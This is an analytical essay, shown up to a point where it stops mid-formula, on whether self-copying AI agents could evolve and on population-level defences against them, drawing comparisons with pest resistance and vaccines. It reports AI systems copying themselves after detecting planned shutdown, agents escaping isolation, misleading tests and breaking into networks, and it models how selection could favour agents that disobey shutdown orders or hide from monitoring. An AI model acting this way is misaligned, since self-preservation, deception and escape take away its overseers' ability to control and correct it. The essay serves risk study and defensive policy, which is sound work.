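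### What the self-copying tests have found

AI systems have also copied themselves in tests. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, breaks self-copying into separate tasks, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a copy. Models could do many of these tasks but could not yet complete the whole process. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported complete copying in a test environment, where a system told to replicate itself made a plan and revised it as problems came up. Systems also succeeded on machines with missing software and limited storage. In some runs, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. These tests show that self-copying is possible, but they do not measure how often it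 would happen.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that AI systems had made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, according to *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels say that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could allow evolution without human control to begin.

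An earlier paper by the three was more cautious, stating that known agents were not capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Both statements can be true, because making one working copy in a test is much easier than keeping a population going. An agent that reaches its model through a company's online service can copy its prompt, tools and notes, but the copies stop working when the company closes the account. An agent that can copy the model's weights avoids this problem, but each copy needs a machine powerful enough to run the model.

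A population grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. Suppose a copy tries to spread to three machines a day and survives for three days. If 10 per cent of its attempts succeed, it leaves 0.9 successors, and 1,000 copies shrink to about 350 in ten generations. If 20 per cent succeed, it leaves 1.8, and the same 1,000 grow to about 357,000. Improving an agent's success rate can therefore have almost no visible effect until copies average more than one successor, and a very large effect after that. Finding and removing copies in half the time would cancel the improvement from 10 to 20 per cent.

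A population can also spread without evolving much, as Mozi has. To test whether AI agents evolve, researchers could let copies alter their own prompts and tools over many generations in a closed network, and record whether successful changes pass to later copies and become more common.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues published their main argument in *PNAS* in April 2026. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and warn that it may soon emerge. In their breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as a dairy farmer decides which cows to breed. In their ecosystem scenario, variants spread by their own success in an open environment, and human control weakens. They argue that selfish replication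 in this second scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in systems as simple as Tierra, where parasites appeared without being designed.

They do not think the danger depends on superhuman intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. It also warns that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape that control.

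Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had disputed an earlier version of this idea in their response to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. Using a framework from Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and is most clearly so when variation is abundant, changes are small and offspring inherit almost everything from their parents. AI developers make large changes on purpose, can partly foresee the effects and borrow improvements from one another's systems. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility as well as performance.

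Both sides agree that intelligent agents, not random errors, produce most of the variation in AI. Boudry and Friederich conclude that the process is less Darwinian, and Müller and colleagues conclude that it could be much faster than biological evolution. These conclusions are compatible. Safety depends on whose purposes guide the changes. The comparison with domestication makes sense if a person chooses them, but not if an agent deliberately rewrites itself to spread more widely.

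The two sides also disagree about existing systems. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites coding agents, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. In the May 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce offspring. Boudry is right that people set the criteria there, as Kumar and colleagues did in Core War. But the Core War warriors exploited flaws in the simulator, so setting the criteria did not let the researchers specify everything the winners would do.

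### Does breeding for ability weaken control?

Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with domestication is that developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, while farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or meat, which do not. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control. In Boudry's view, intelligence alone will not give a system a drive to survive or dominate. Somebody would have to program that drive, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

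The July break-in supports part of each argument. Some agents took risks that ended their own runs, which fits Boudry's claim that ability does not automatically bring a drive for self-preservation. But the incident also shows that agents can escape control without such a drive. A chess computer can only choose moves, however good it becomes, while an agent with tools and network access can use its ability in ways its operators never considered. Müller and colleagues were right to worry that ability could weaken control, but the incident doesn't show that evolution was the cause.

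Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics. But an agent, unlike a dog, can be copied 50,000 times in a day. If 1,000 independent tests of an agent find no failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Among 50,000 copies, that would mean about 150 failures. Testing agents one at a time will also miss any failure that happens only when hundreds of them communicate.

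The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it could give AI systems power over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry replies that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but that a deployed language model's future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Developers also tend to retrain models they catch deceiving people.

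By this standard, the July agents' attempts to mislead the test only looked like deception, since no agent stood to gain offspring. Their behaviour was still harmful. Attacking agents could meet Boudry's condition if an operator copies those that last longest inside other people's networks, because agents that hide well from monitoring would then leave more successors. Whether an agent "wants" to deceive anyone would matter little, just as it matters little for a moth with false eyes on its wings. Retraining selects only against deception that developers detect.

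### If agents did spread by themselves

Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild could be dangerous and that attempts to remove it could select for forms that are harder to remove. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The disagreement is over how near this is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner, as with antibiotics. In his replies to readers, he describes computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s without bringing down the internet.

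That experiment is reassuring about self-copying programs in general, but much less so about those that evolve. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution, because the viruses have no source of mutations. Some malware alters its own code to avoid recognition, but changing its appearance is different from finding a new way into a machine. In the contest over household devices, people wrote nearly all the new methods.

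Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly, but neither tendency is a safe guide to a particular contest. In the Belgian pond, the bacterium that infects *Daphnia* became more harmful over the decades, although both species survived. A permanent contest between attackers and defenders could likewise cause heavy losses every year without either side winning.

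Müller and colleagues' warning about imperfect control also needs qualifying. Removing half the copies may favour those that are hardest to find, but removing nearly all of them can end the population before a resistant variant appears. The phages in the early contests with *E. coli* B lost this way. Imperfect control is most likely to backfire when many varied copies survive and pass on whatever saved them.

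The April paper's most far-reaching claim is that evolvable AI could be a major transition in evolution, comparable to the appearance of multicellular life. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks is doubtful. He notes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that systems also grow more complex and combine into larger units during ordinary evolution, so these trends do not yet show that a major transition is under way. The prediction that rival cyber agents would shape one another does not depend on whether evolvable AI is a major transition.

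### When the target does some of the selecting

Boudry and Müller and colleagues write mostly about AI in general. Cyber agents fit neither scenario neatly. Operators choose which agents to copy, much as farmers choose which cows to breed, but defenders determine which agents survive, whereas farmers do not usually face an opponent who removes their tamest cows.

Authorities could take over the channel an operator uses to control a thousand agents and send a false shutdown order, much as somebody did with the Mozi botnet. Agents that reliably obey such orders would disappear, and less reliable ones would be more likely to survive. If the operator then rebuilt the group from the survivors, disobedience would become more common, although neither the operator nor the authorities want it.

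In an invented example, one agent in ten is unreliable at the start. Each month, half of the obedient agents and four-fifths of the unreliable ones survive, and the operator replaces the losses with copies of the survivors in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of unreliable to obedient agents is therefore multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each month. The unreliable share rises from 10 per cent to 31 per cent after three months, 65 per cent after six and 92 per cent after ten. To hold it at 10 per cent, the operator would have to recognise and discard three-eighths of the surviving unreliable agents every month, which would reduce their survival rate to that of the obedient agents (0.8 × (1 − 3/8) = 0.5).

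This example is an objection to Boudry's reply about criminals. Müller and colleagues had pointed out that adversaries would select AI for its ability to attack. Boudry answered that people would still be breeding such agents for traits the breeders valued, so any harm would come from human intentions. That answer holds for an agent's skill at breaking in, but not for disobedience in this example, which spreads because of what defenders do and against the breeder's interests. The example does require that agents pass unreliability on to their copies. If the operator always starts new agents from the same clean prompt and notes, the disobedient share will not build up.

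Having many operators would not necessarily produce many kinds of agent. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can download and modify a model, the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry calls this a multi-breeder scenario and says that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, just as dog owners produced many breeds. But the comparison with dogs works only if the breeders want different things, and criminal operators mostly want agents that get into systems, stay there and make money. In a simulation by Willis and colleagues, users who all copied whatever had the highest payoff mostly ended up with selfish assistants. Different targets could still produce different types of agent, as different devices and countries did for Mirai's variants.

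Competition can also lead operators to supervise their agents less closely. If one group approves every step and another lets its agents act alone, the second may reach valuable targets first, and other groups may copy it. This can happen without any agent escaping. Operators still have reason to limit this, because an agent that acts alone can also attack the wrong target, expose its operator or waste money. Defending companies have more reason than attackers to keep people in charge, because a careless defence disrupts their own business.

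The comparison with domestication is therefore most convincing for defending agents whose owners test and replace them centrally, and least convincing for attacking agents that operators rebuild from whatever survived. Most populations will lie between the two scenarios. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will find the distinction hard to use until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

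Two reasonable first measures for cyber agents would be the share of new copies that no person approved and the average number of successors an agent leaves when its operator does nothing. Both were zero in the July incident, as far as the investigation shows. If the second rose above one, stopping the operator would no longer stop the agents.

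## Resistance in farming and medicine: measures that held and one that backfired

Farmers and vets have long dealt with pests and pathogens that spread on their own and evolve resistance to whatever is used to kill them. Some of their measures have stayed effective for years. One of the best documented protects cotton from the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat the seeds inside the boll, where sprays rarely reach them.

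### Refuges of ordinary cotton

Since 1996, farmers have planted cotton engineered to make an insect-killing protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. When a caterpillar eats the cotton, the protein binds to a molecule in its gut and destroys the cells there. Some mutations alter that molecule and make the insect resistant, much as bacteria resist phages by altering a receptor.

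A pink bollworm inherits one copy of the gene for this molecule from each parent. It survives on Bt cotton only if both copies are resistant, which makes the resistance recessive. If one copy in a thousand is resistant, about one insect in 500 has a single resistant copy, and only one in a million (0.001²) has two.

The refuge strategy takes advantage of this. Farmers plant some ordinary cotton near the Bt cotton, and susceptible moths breed there in large numbers. A rare survivor from the Bt field will almost certainly mate with a moth from the refuge. Most of their offspring inherit only one resistant copy, and Bt cotton kills them if it makes enough of the protein. Advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested aiming for 500 susceptible moths per survivor. At that ratio, a survivor would mate with another survivor only about once in 500 matings.

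EPA's *Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* (2001) lists the strategy's assumptions: one gene controls resistance, resistance is recessive and rare at the start, and moths from the two kinds of field mate at random. A simple model shows how much depends on the second assumption. Let v be the refuge's share of the cotton and p the frequency of resistant copies. If Bt cotton kills every insect that lacks two resistant copies, the frequency in the next generation is

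p′ = [pv + p²(1 − v)] / [v + p²(1 − v)].

While resistance is rare, p rises by only about p²(1 − v)/v per generation. With a 20 per cent refuge and p at 0.001, it rises by 0.4 per cent. The table shows how many generations pass before half of all copies are resistant, and how much sooner this happens if Bt cotton kills only half of the insects with one resistant copy.

| Refuge (% of cotton) | Bt kills all single-copy carriers | Bt kills half of them |
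|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 60 | 4 |
| 20 | About 260 | 7 |
| 80 | About 4,000 | About 60 |

A weak dose of toxin speeds up resistance far more than a small refuge does. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) concludes that abundant refuges can make up for some unfavourable conditions, but in this model making up for the weaker dose takes an 80 per cent refuge. In a simulation of Bt sugarcane, *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance* found that resistance developed readily when it was dominant (one copy of the gene was enough), even if the plants made two different toxins.

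Resistance may also have been more common in the field than one copy in a thousand. *Novel Pink Bollworm Resistance to the Bt Toxin Cry 1Ac* reports a frequency of 0.024 from tests on insects from the southwestern United States in 2001–2005, although the true figure would be lower if some single-copy carriers survived the test. In the model, even a 25 per cent refuge would delay resistance by only about 18 generations from that starting frequency, and this moth can complete several generations a year. Yet monitoring from 1997 to 2007 found no increase in resistance.

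Something besides dilution must have helped if the estimate is roughly right. Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, point to two disadvantages of resistant insects: they do worse than susceptible insects on ordinary cotton, and they do worse on Bt cotton than on ordinary cotton. Suppose a susceptible insect on ordinary cotton leaves one successor, a resistant insect there leaves 1 − c, and a resistant insect on Bt cotton leaves k. Resistance then declines whenever

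(1 − v)k < vc,

that is, when resistant insects lose more in the refuge than they gain in the Bt fields. With k at 0.08 and c at 0.4, for example, resistance rises if 13 per cent of the cotton is ordinary (0.070 against 0.052) and falls if 25 per cent is (0.060 against 0.100). A refuge therefore supplies susceptible mates and also gives resistance a place to be a disadvantage.

### The same moth in three countries

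In Arizona, most farmers planted the refuges that EPA required. Ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the state's cotton every year from 1996 to 2005, well above the required minimum of 5 per cent, and the pink bollworm moth stayed susceptible. From 2006, EPA let farmers there stop planting refuges because a regional eradication programme was releasing huge numbers of sterile moths. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the pink bollworm eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States.

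Sterile moths work much better once Bt cotton has reduced the wild population. Suppose wild moths multiply fivefold each generation if left alone. Releasing a million sterile moths among a million wild ones makes half the wild moths' matings fail, so the population still grows 2.5-fold. If Bt cotton has already cut the wild population to 50,000, only one mating in 21 is fertile after the same release, and the next generation numbers about 12,000. Sterile moths also replace the refuge, because a resistant survivor that mates with one has no offspring.

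The history fits this explanation. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* reports that sterile releases, which began in 1968, kept the moth from establishing itself in California's San Joaquin Valley for more than 20 years. But the moth still caused heavy losses elsewhere, and it was eradicated only after farmers had adopted Bt cotton. The programme also used other tactics, so we cannot tell from its success how much each one contributed.

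China never required refuges. Ordinary cotton made up about 13 per cent of the cotton in the Yangtze River Valley in 2007–2009, and resistance there began to rise. Many farmers then switched to cheaper seed, which growers produce by letting a hybrid of Bt and ordinary cotton pollinate itself. About a quarter of the plants from this seed lack the Bt gene, so farmers were planting refuges unintentionally. Tests in 2011–2015 showed the moth becoming susceptible again, and it remained susceptible until at least 2017.

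India required farmers to plant refuges of at least 20 per cent, but most did not. Legal planting of Bt cotton began in 2002, and researchers found resistance in moths collected in 2008. A second kind of Bt cotton, introduced in 2006, made two toxins. If resistance to each toxin is independent and occurs in one insect in a million, only one in a trillion should resist both. But many farmers kept growing one-toxin cotton, which let the moth evolve resistance to one toxin at a time. By 2015 resistance to the two-toxin cotton was widespread.

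Fabrick and colleagues conclude that management, rather than genetics, explains the difference between the three countries, because resistance involves the same genes in all of them. But resistant copies of those genes could have been more common in India from the start, because India may be part of the moth's original range. The reversal in China is better evidence for the effect of management, because resistance fell within one region after the share of ordinary cotton rose.

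Genetic tests that look only for known mutations can also miss resistance as it spreads. *Cadherin repeat 5 mutation associated with Bt resistance* describes a search for four known resistant versions of the cadherin gene in 436 moths from resistant Indian populations. The search found none of them, but when researchers sequenced the gene in eight moths, they found eight new versions.

### Why farmers skipped the refuges

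A farmer who plants a refuge bears the full loss from caterpillars there, but every farmer in the region benefits. *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the pest's susceptibility as a shared resource that individual farmers have a reason to overuse. Indian companies supplied refuge seed in a separate bag, so farmers could leave it unplanted. Unauthorised sellers usually supplied no refuge seed at all, and auditing more than seven million growers was impractical.

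Australia had more success. Its cotton growers sign contracts that require refuges, the seed company audits them, and growers' representatives help set the rules. Wealth and regulation alone are not enough, because many American growers have neglected their refuges and pests in some regions have become resistant. Since 2018, Indian agencies have promoted mixing ordinary seed into the same bag so that growers cannot skip the refuge. But caterpillars that crawl between plants may get a partial dose, which favours insects with a single copy of a resistance gene.

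*25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) reports a survey that found unauthorised herbicide-tolerant Bt cotton still growing on 24 to 30 per cent of the country's cotton area. Nearly 42 per cent of the samples tested carried four added genes, including one for Vip3A, an insecticidal protein that India has never approved. Seed industry groups supported the survey and have an interest in its findings. Still, the findings point to widespread use of a new toxin outside any resistance programme, which is how trouble with the first one began.

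### A vaccine that keeps deadly strains in circulation

The refuge strategy tries to keep resistance rare. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a herpesvirus infection that causes tumours and paralysis in chickens, show how a defence can instead help the most harmful form of an opponent. Farmers have vaccinated against the disease since 1970 with leaky vaccines, which prevent illness but not infection or transmission. The disease seldom killed birds before the 1950s, but some of today's strains kill every unvaccinated bird they infect.

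A virus that kills its host quickly has little time to spread, which normally limits how deadly it can become. A leaky vaccine removes this limit by keeping the host alive. Read, Baigent and colleagues tested this idea with five strains of the virus in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (2015). For each strain, they infected 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated chicks. Among the unvaccinated birds, the mildest strain killed 60 per cent over two months, and the two deadliest killed all the birds they infected within ten days. Only a few vaccinated birds died, all late in the experiment.

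The researchers also measured the virus in the dust that the birds shed. Vaccinated birds shed less of it at any given time, but they lived much longer. For the deadliest strains, vaccination raised the total shed by several orders of magnitude, above the total for the mildest strain.

In a second experiment, Read and colleagues housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones:

| Strain | Infected birds | What happened to them | What happened to their companions |
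|---|---|---|---|
| The two deadliest | Unvaccinated | All died within 10 days | None caught the virus |
| The two deadliest | Vaccinated | Survived 30 days or more | All caught it and died |
| Slightly less deadly | Unvaccinated | All died about 6 days later than with the deadliest strains | All caught it and died |
| Slightly less deadly | Vaccinated | Lived longer | All caught it, typically 9 days sooner |

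Unvaccinated birds infected with the slightly milder strain lived a few days longer, which was long enough to spread it. The deadliest strains could spread only from birds that were protected, either by the vaccine itself or by antibodies inherited from vaccinated mothers. In commercial chickens, the deadliest strain also spread to vaccinated companions, which stayed infectious for about two weeks longer than unvaccinated companions did.

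These experiments show that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation, but not that it created them. The disease was already becoming more severe before the first vaccine. Read and colleagues mention other possible causes, including crowding, genetically similar flocks and the shorter lives of modern meat chickens. If a chicken will be slaughtered at a few weeks old anyway, a virus that kills it early loses less time in which to spread. Vaccination has also greatly reduced the industry's losses, so the harm fell mainly on birds that had no protection.

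*Livestock disease resilience* describes later experiments in which a leaky vaccine helped even unvaccinated birds. They were less likely to fall ill if the infected birds around them had been vaccinated, apparently because they received a smaller dose of virus. The two findings are compatible because the smaller dose helps against strains that would have spread without vaccination, while the main danger is that vaccination lets a strain spread that would otherwise have killed its hosts too fast.

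The danger is also specific to certain diseases. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, point out that the original theory depended heavily on a particular trade-off between transmission, death and recovery. If something other than the host's death limits a pathogen's spread, preventing deaths does less to favour deadlier strains. Most human vaccines in wide use also block transmission, so the pathogen cannot evolve in vaccinated people.

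Evolved resistance can produce the same effect without a vaccine. Myxoma virus, which Australia released to control rabbits, at first became less deadly. It became deadlier again once the rabbits had evolved resistance, probably because resistant rabbits survived long enough to spread the more lethal strains. The effect depends on whether a defence reduces the harm of an infection more than it reduces the opponent's chance to spread.

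### Many kinds of immunity at once

Bacteria can stop a phage from spreading if they differ enough in their defences. In *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system* (van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues, 2016), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with a working CRISPR system drove a phage extinct within five days, even though a phage needs only one mutation to escape a CRISPR match. Bacteria with CRISPR disabled evolved resistance by changing their surfaces instead, and the phage was still there after 30 days.

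The researchers suspected that variety protected the bacteria, since each lineage had stored different pieces of the phage's DNA. To test this, they isolated 48 immune clones and grew them singly or in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48, always alongside bacteria with surface resistance. Phage numbers stayed high in 44 of the 48 cultures with a single immune clone, but the phage quickly died out in every culture with all 48 clones.

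Phages that could overcome immunity appeared within two days in 43 of the 48 single-clone cultures, but Van Houte and colleagues detected none in mixtures of 24 or 48 clones. The mixtures also had a growth advantage of about 50 per cent over their best members grown alone, which suggests that they did not succeed just because they contained a few clones that the phage could not beat.

The protection comes partly from simple arithmetic. A phage that enters an immune cell is destroyed, so it gets only one attempt. Suppose an infected cell releases enough phages that ten of them reach another cell. In a culture of one clone, a phage that has escaped that clone's immunity leaves ten successors. If there are n equally common clones and it can infect only one of them, it leaves

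10/n.

With 6 clones, the phage leaves an average of 1.7 offspring and spreads, while with 12 it leaves 0.8 and dies out. Diversity also makes further adaptation harder, because a shrinking phage population produces fewer mutants and each clone requires a different mutation. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* found a similar diversity threshold in simulations, above which the phage was likely to die out.

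Diversity stops helping if the phage has a general way around the defence. When Van Houte and colleagues gave the same phage a gene that blocks CRISPR, it persisted however many clones there were. Diversity can also disappear. In the 30-day experiment in *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures*, the bacteria at first acquired very diverse immunity, but bacteria with altered pili could then take over and let the phage survive. Whether this happened depended on how many phages the bacteria faced and how often new ones arrived.

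### Diversity on the attacking side

Diversity can also help attackers. In the experiment by Castledine and colleagues, SBW25 bacteria exposed to two types of phage stopped gaining resistance after the fourth day. The phages kept improving until the experiment ended on day 12, and the bacteria became steadily more vulnerable.

The two phages differed by only eight mutations, and the second was probably a contaminant from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. The second phage mattered because no easy change protected the bacteria from both. About half of the bacteria that evolved resistance to the first phage also resisted the second, but those that evolved resistance to the second remained vulnerable to the first. The phages' gains were small, since on average about 91 per cent of the bacteria were still resistant. The experiment therefore shows diversity slowing one side's adaptation,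 not a measure that limited the attacker.

### Which conditions software lacks

Some of these measures depend on mating, and others depend only on who leaves more successors:

| Measure | Condition | Does it depend on mating? |
|---|---|---|
| Diluting resistance with susceptible mates | Resistance is recessive and the dose kills single-copy carriers | Yes |
| Releasing sterile insects | Wild insects waste matings on them | Yes |
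| Keeping places where resistance is a disadvantage | Resistance carries a large enough penalty | No |
| Using two toxins together | No single change defeats both | No |
| Blocking transmission as well as illness | Few infections get through | No |
| Varying the defences | Each method of attack beats few of them, and failures are costly | No |

The loss of dilution matters a great deal for software because an AI agent's copies inherit its whole method, so mixing it with weaker agents does not weaken its successors. Suppose resistant insects reproduced by copying themselves and resistance had no disadvantage. With a 20 per cent refuge, they would leave five times as many successors as susceptible insects. Starting from one in a million, they would make up half the population in 9 generations, whereas dilution by mating delays resistance for about 260 generations.

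Refuges could still slow the spread of resistance in a population whose members copy themselves, and could reverse it if the penalty were large enough. The inequality (1 − v)k < vc applies without mating because it only compares the successors of resistant and susceptible types. But it cannot hold when the penalty c is zero, and it is uncertain whether a broader range of methods carries any penalty for an attacking agent.

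Using two defences together can work against attackers that do not mate, provided the attackers cannot overcome the defences one at a time. Insects combine two kinds of resistance by mating, and agents could do so by copying each other's methods, as rival botnets copied passwords. A company that runs two defences together gains less if its neighbours run each one alone, because attackers can then practise against each defence separately.

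The benefit of varied defences depends on how much a failed attack harms the attacker. A phage that enters the wrong bacterium is destroyed, while an agent that fails against one network can usually try the next. In the example with 12 clones, a phage that could survive failed attempts and keep trying until it found the right cell would leave ten successors instead of 0.8. Varied defences would still force an attacker to learn several methods, but they would be much less likely to drive it extinct unless each failed attempt exposed it or used up something it could not easily replace.

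## Measures proposed for populations of cyber agents

Some of the measures proposed for cyber agents act on whole populations, much as a farmer who plants a refuge changes which insects reproduce without having to find any particular insect. These measures change how often agents encounter targets, what agents can run on, who may copy or alter them, how alike their targets are, or how many survive a removal campaign. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary malware and mathematical models, because no known population of AI agents has yet sustained itself in the wild.

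### Fewer encounters

Defenders can reduce encounters by dividing a network into zones and restricting traffic between them. If 1,000 machines share one open network, an agent on any of them can try to attack the other 999. With ten closed zones of 100 machines each, it can try only 99 until it gets through a gateway. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) recommends this for power, water and fuel systems, so that an agent in a water treatment controller cannot move to the electricity grid.

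The evidence from software mostly shows what happens on open networks. In 2017 the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world and did more than $14 billion of damage, although each was only a few hundred kilobytes long and could not adapt. Their spread shows how far a simple program can get, but not how much zones would have helped.

Zones also change which agents succeed. Agents that steal an administrator's login or misuse a permitted connection will get further than the rest, and operators will copy them. If every gateway runs the same product, a method that gets through one will get through all of them. Because attackers seldom reach the inner zones, the defences there may be badly out of date when one does.

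Developers can also try to keep agents away from one another, but the July agents got round OpenAI's attempt to isolate them.

### Computing power, accounts and money

An AI agent needs either a powerful machine or an account with a company that runs its model, so suppliers could limit the number of agents by refusing service. However, cloud companies' identity checks currently do little more than confirm a means of payment.

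Anthropic's response to the 2025 espionage campaign is the best example of this measure at work. The company detected the campaign within roughly ten days and banned the accounts behind it. But bans remove only operators who depend on a watchful supplier. Some operators will open accounts under better false identities, steal other customers' access keys, or take over machines, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency. Others will run an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, on hardware that no supplier monitors.

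Unpublished models are harder to steal because their weights often take up terabytes. If a data centre caps outgoing data at ten gigabytes a day, copying out a two-terabyte model takes 200 days, by which time a newer model may have replaced it. An agent's prompt, notes and tools are far smaller and could easily be copied out under such a cap. Caps also help only where somebody enforces them. Dubber and Lazar list four breaches, including one at AT&T in 2024, in which hundreds of gigabytes were stolen without being detected in time.

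### Strays from a growing source

Ecologists call a population a sink if it would die out without arrivals from elsewhere, and they call the population that supplies it a source. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, applies this idea to agents that copy themselves. Let H be the number of authorised agents and U the number of strays, which are copies running where nobody permitted them. In the next generation,

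H′ = aH and U′ = bU + cH,

where a is the number of authorised successors per authorised agent, b the number of successors per stray, and c the number of new strays per authorised agent.

In this invented example, authorised agents start at 1,000 and double each generation (a = 2), each stray leaves half a successor on average (b = 0.5), and every 100 authorised agents produce one new stray (c = 0.01).

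| Generation | Authorised agents | Strays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 25 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 213 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 6,827 |

A tester who followed any one stray would see its line die out, and yet there are about 6,800 strays after ten generations. Three-quarters of them came directly from authorised agents in the last generation. Hunting strays therefore helps much less than limiting the source:

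| Change from the start | Strays after ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 6,827 |
| Strays leave 0.25 successors each | 5,851 |
| Strays leave no successors | 5,120 |
| Authorised agents produce half as many strays | 3,413 |
| The authorised population stays at 1,000 | 20 |

The July break-in is the closest real case, since the size of the group depended on how many agents OpenAI launched.

Every new stray is also another chance for a dangerous variant to appear. Cadotte compares this with a virus that spreads poorly in a new host but keeps crossing over until it adapts. The doubling population produces 10,230 new strays in ten generations. If one new stray in 10,000 can leave more than one successor, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of these strays can do so. A population held at 1,000 produces 100 new strays in the same period, and the chance is 1 per cent.

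Selection can also increase the average number of strays that authorised agents produce. In another invented example, most agents produce 0.5 strays per 100 agents, but 1 per cent are a variant that produces 5 per 100 and copies itself 20 per cent faster. After 20 generations, this variant makes up 28 per cent of the population and the average has risen from 0.55 strays per 100 agents to 1.76, although neither type of agent has changed. A developer who measured the average only once, before deployment, would miss the rise.

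### Who may alter a successor

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose treating model variants "as genetic material", according to the abstract of their paper in The Living Library. Rana and Singh suggest that regulators could do this by first checking whether a system can start new instances, whether changes persist in later ones, what produces those changes, what rewards them, and what the system can reach outside itself. Developers of high-impact agents would then keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and altered models. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and no agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

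Restricting variation would help defenders because a population that never changes, like the Mozi botnet, keeps relying on flaws they already know about.

Signatures, however, show only that nobody has altered a file. They do not cover what an agent reads after it starts. The July agents picked up techniques from a message board, so their prompts could have been identical to the approved ones. Selection would favour any kind of inheritance that the records omit.

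Many animals partly solve this problem by setting aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm early in development, so a mutation in a skin cell can spread within the body but cannot reach the offspring. A developer could likewise let working agents multiply for a task, delete their notes at the end, and start every new group from a protected master copy. Cadotte warns that cancer still arises in bodies with such controls, because cells compete even when they cannot contribute to the next generation. Similarly, a harmful variant of an agent could still spread within a single long task.

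### Different defences, and defences that change

The Mirai botnet is the best software evidence for varied defences, because one factory password could give access to thousands of devices. If the manufacturer had given each device its own password, that password would have worked on only one. Varying passwords takes little work, whereas running two operating systems means maintaining and patching both.

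Selection would favour agents that identify a system before choosing a method. Variety therefore works best where an attacker gets few tries, as with Mirai's ten guesses, or where failures use up its resources. Decoys can help use up those resources. When researchers ran AI attackers on networks containing decoys, the attackers spent about 90 per cent of their commands on the decoys.

Defenders can also vary their defences over time, but Cadotte shows that this can make them less effective. A hypothetical population of agents on two cloud platforms, A and B, illustrates the problem. Under one set of rules, each agent on B sets up two on A before defenders remove it, while agents on A leave no successors. Under the other set, the platforms swap roles. If defenders keep either set, every agent is gone within two generations. If they alternate every generation, 100 agents on B become 200 on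 A, then 400 on B, then 800 on A. In a less extreme version, the population declined in the long run if defenders kept each set of rules for at least two generations. Anyone who tests two defences separately should therefore also test switching between them.

### A threshold for takeoff

Removing most of a population may be enough if the survivors need one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model N agents that try to gain access to more computing power and set up new agents there. During each attempt, which lasts a time τ, a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost because defenders find them or their resources run out. If agents work alone, each succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average:

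τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population then grows whenever q is above μ/κ, whatever its size. If all the agents collaborate on one attempt, the chance of success depends on how many there are:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the work but solves a constant share of the cases still unsolved, and a larger group can do more work. If a test group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀,

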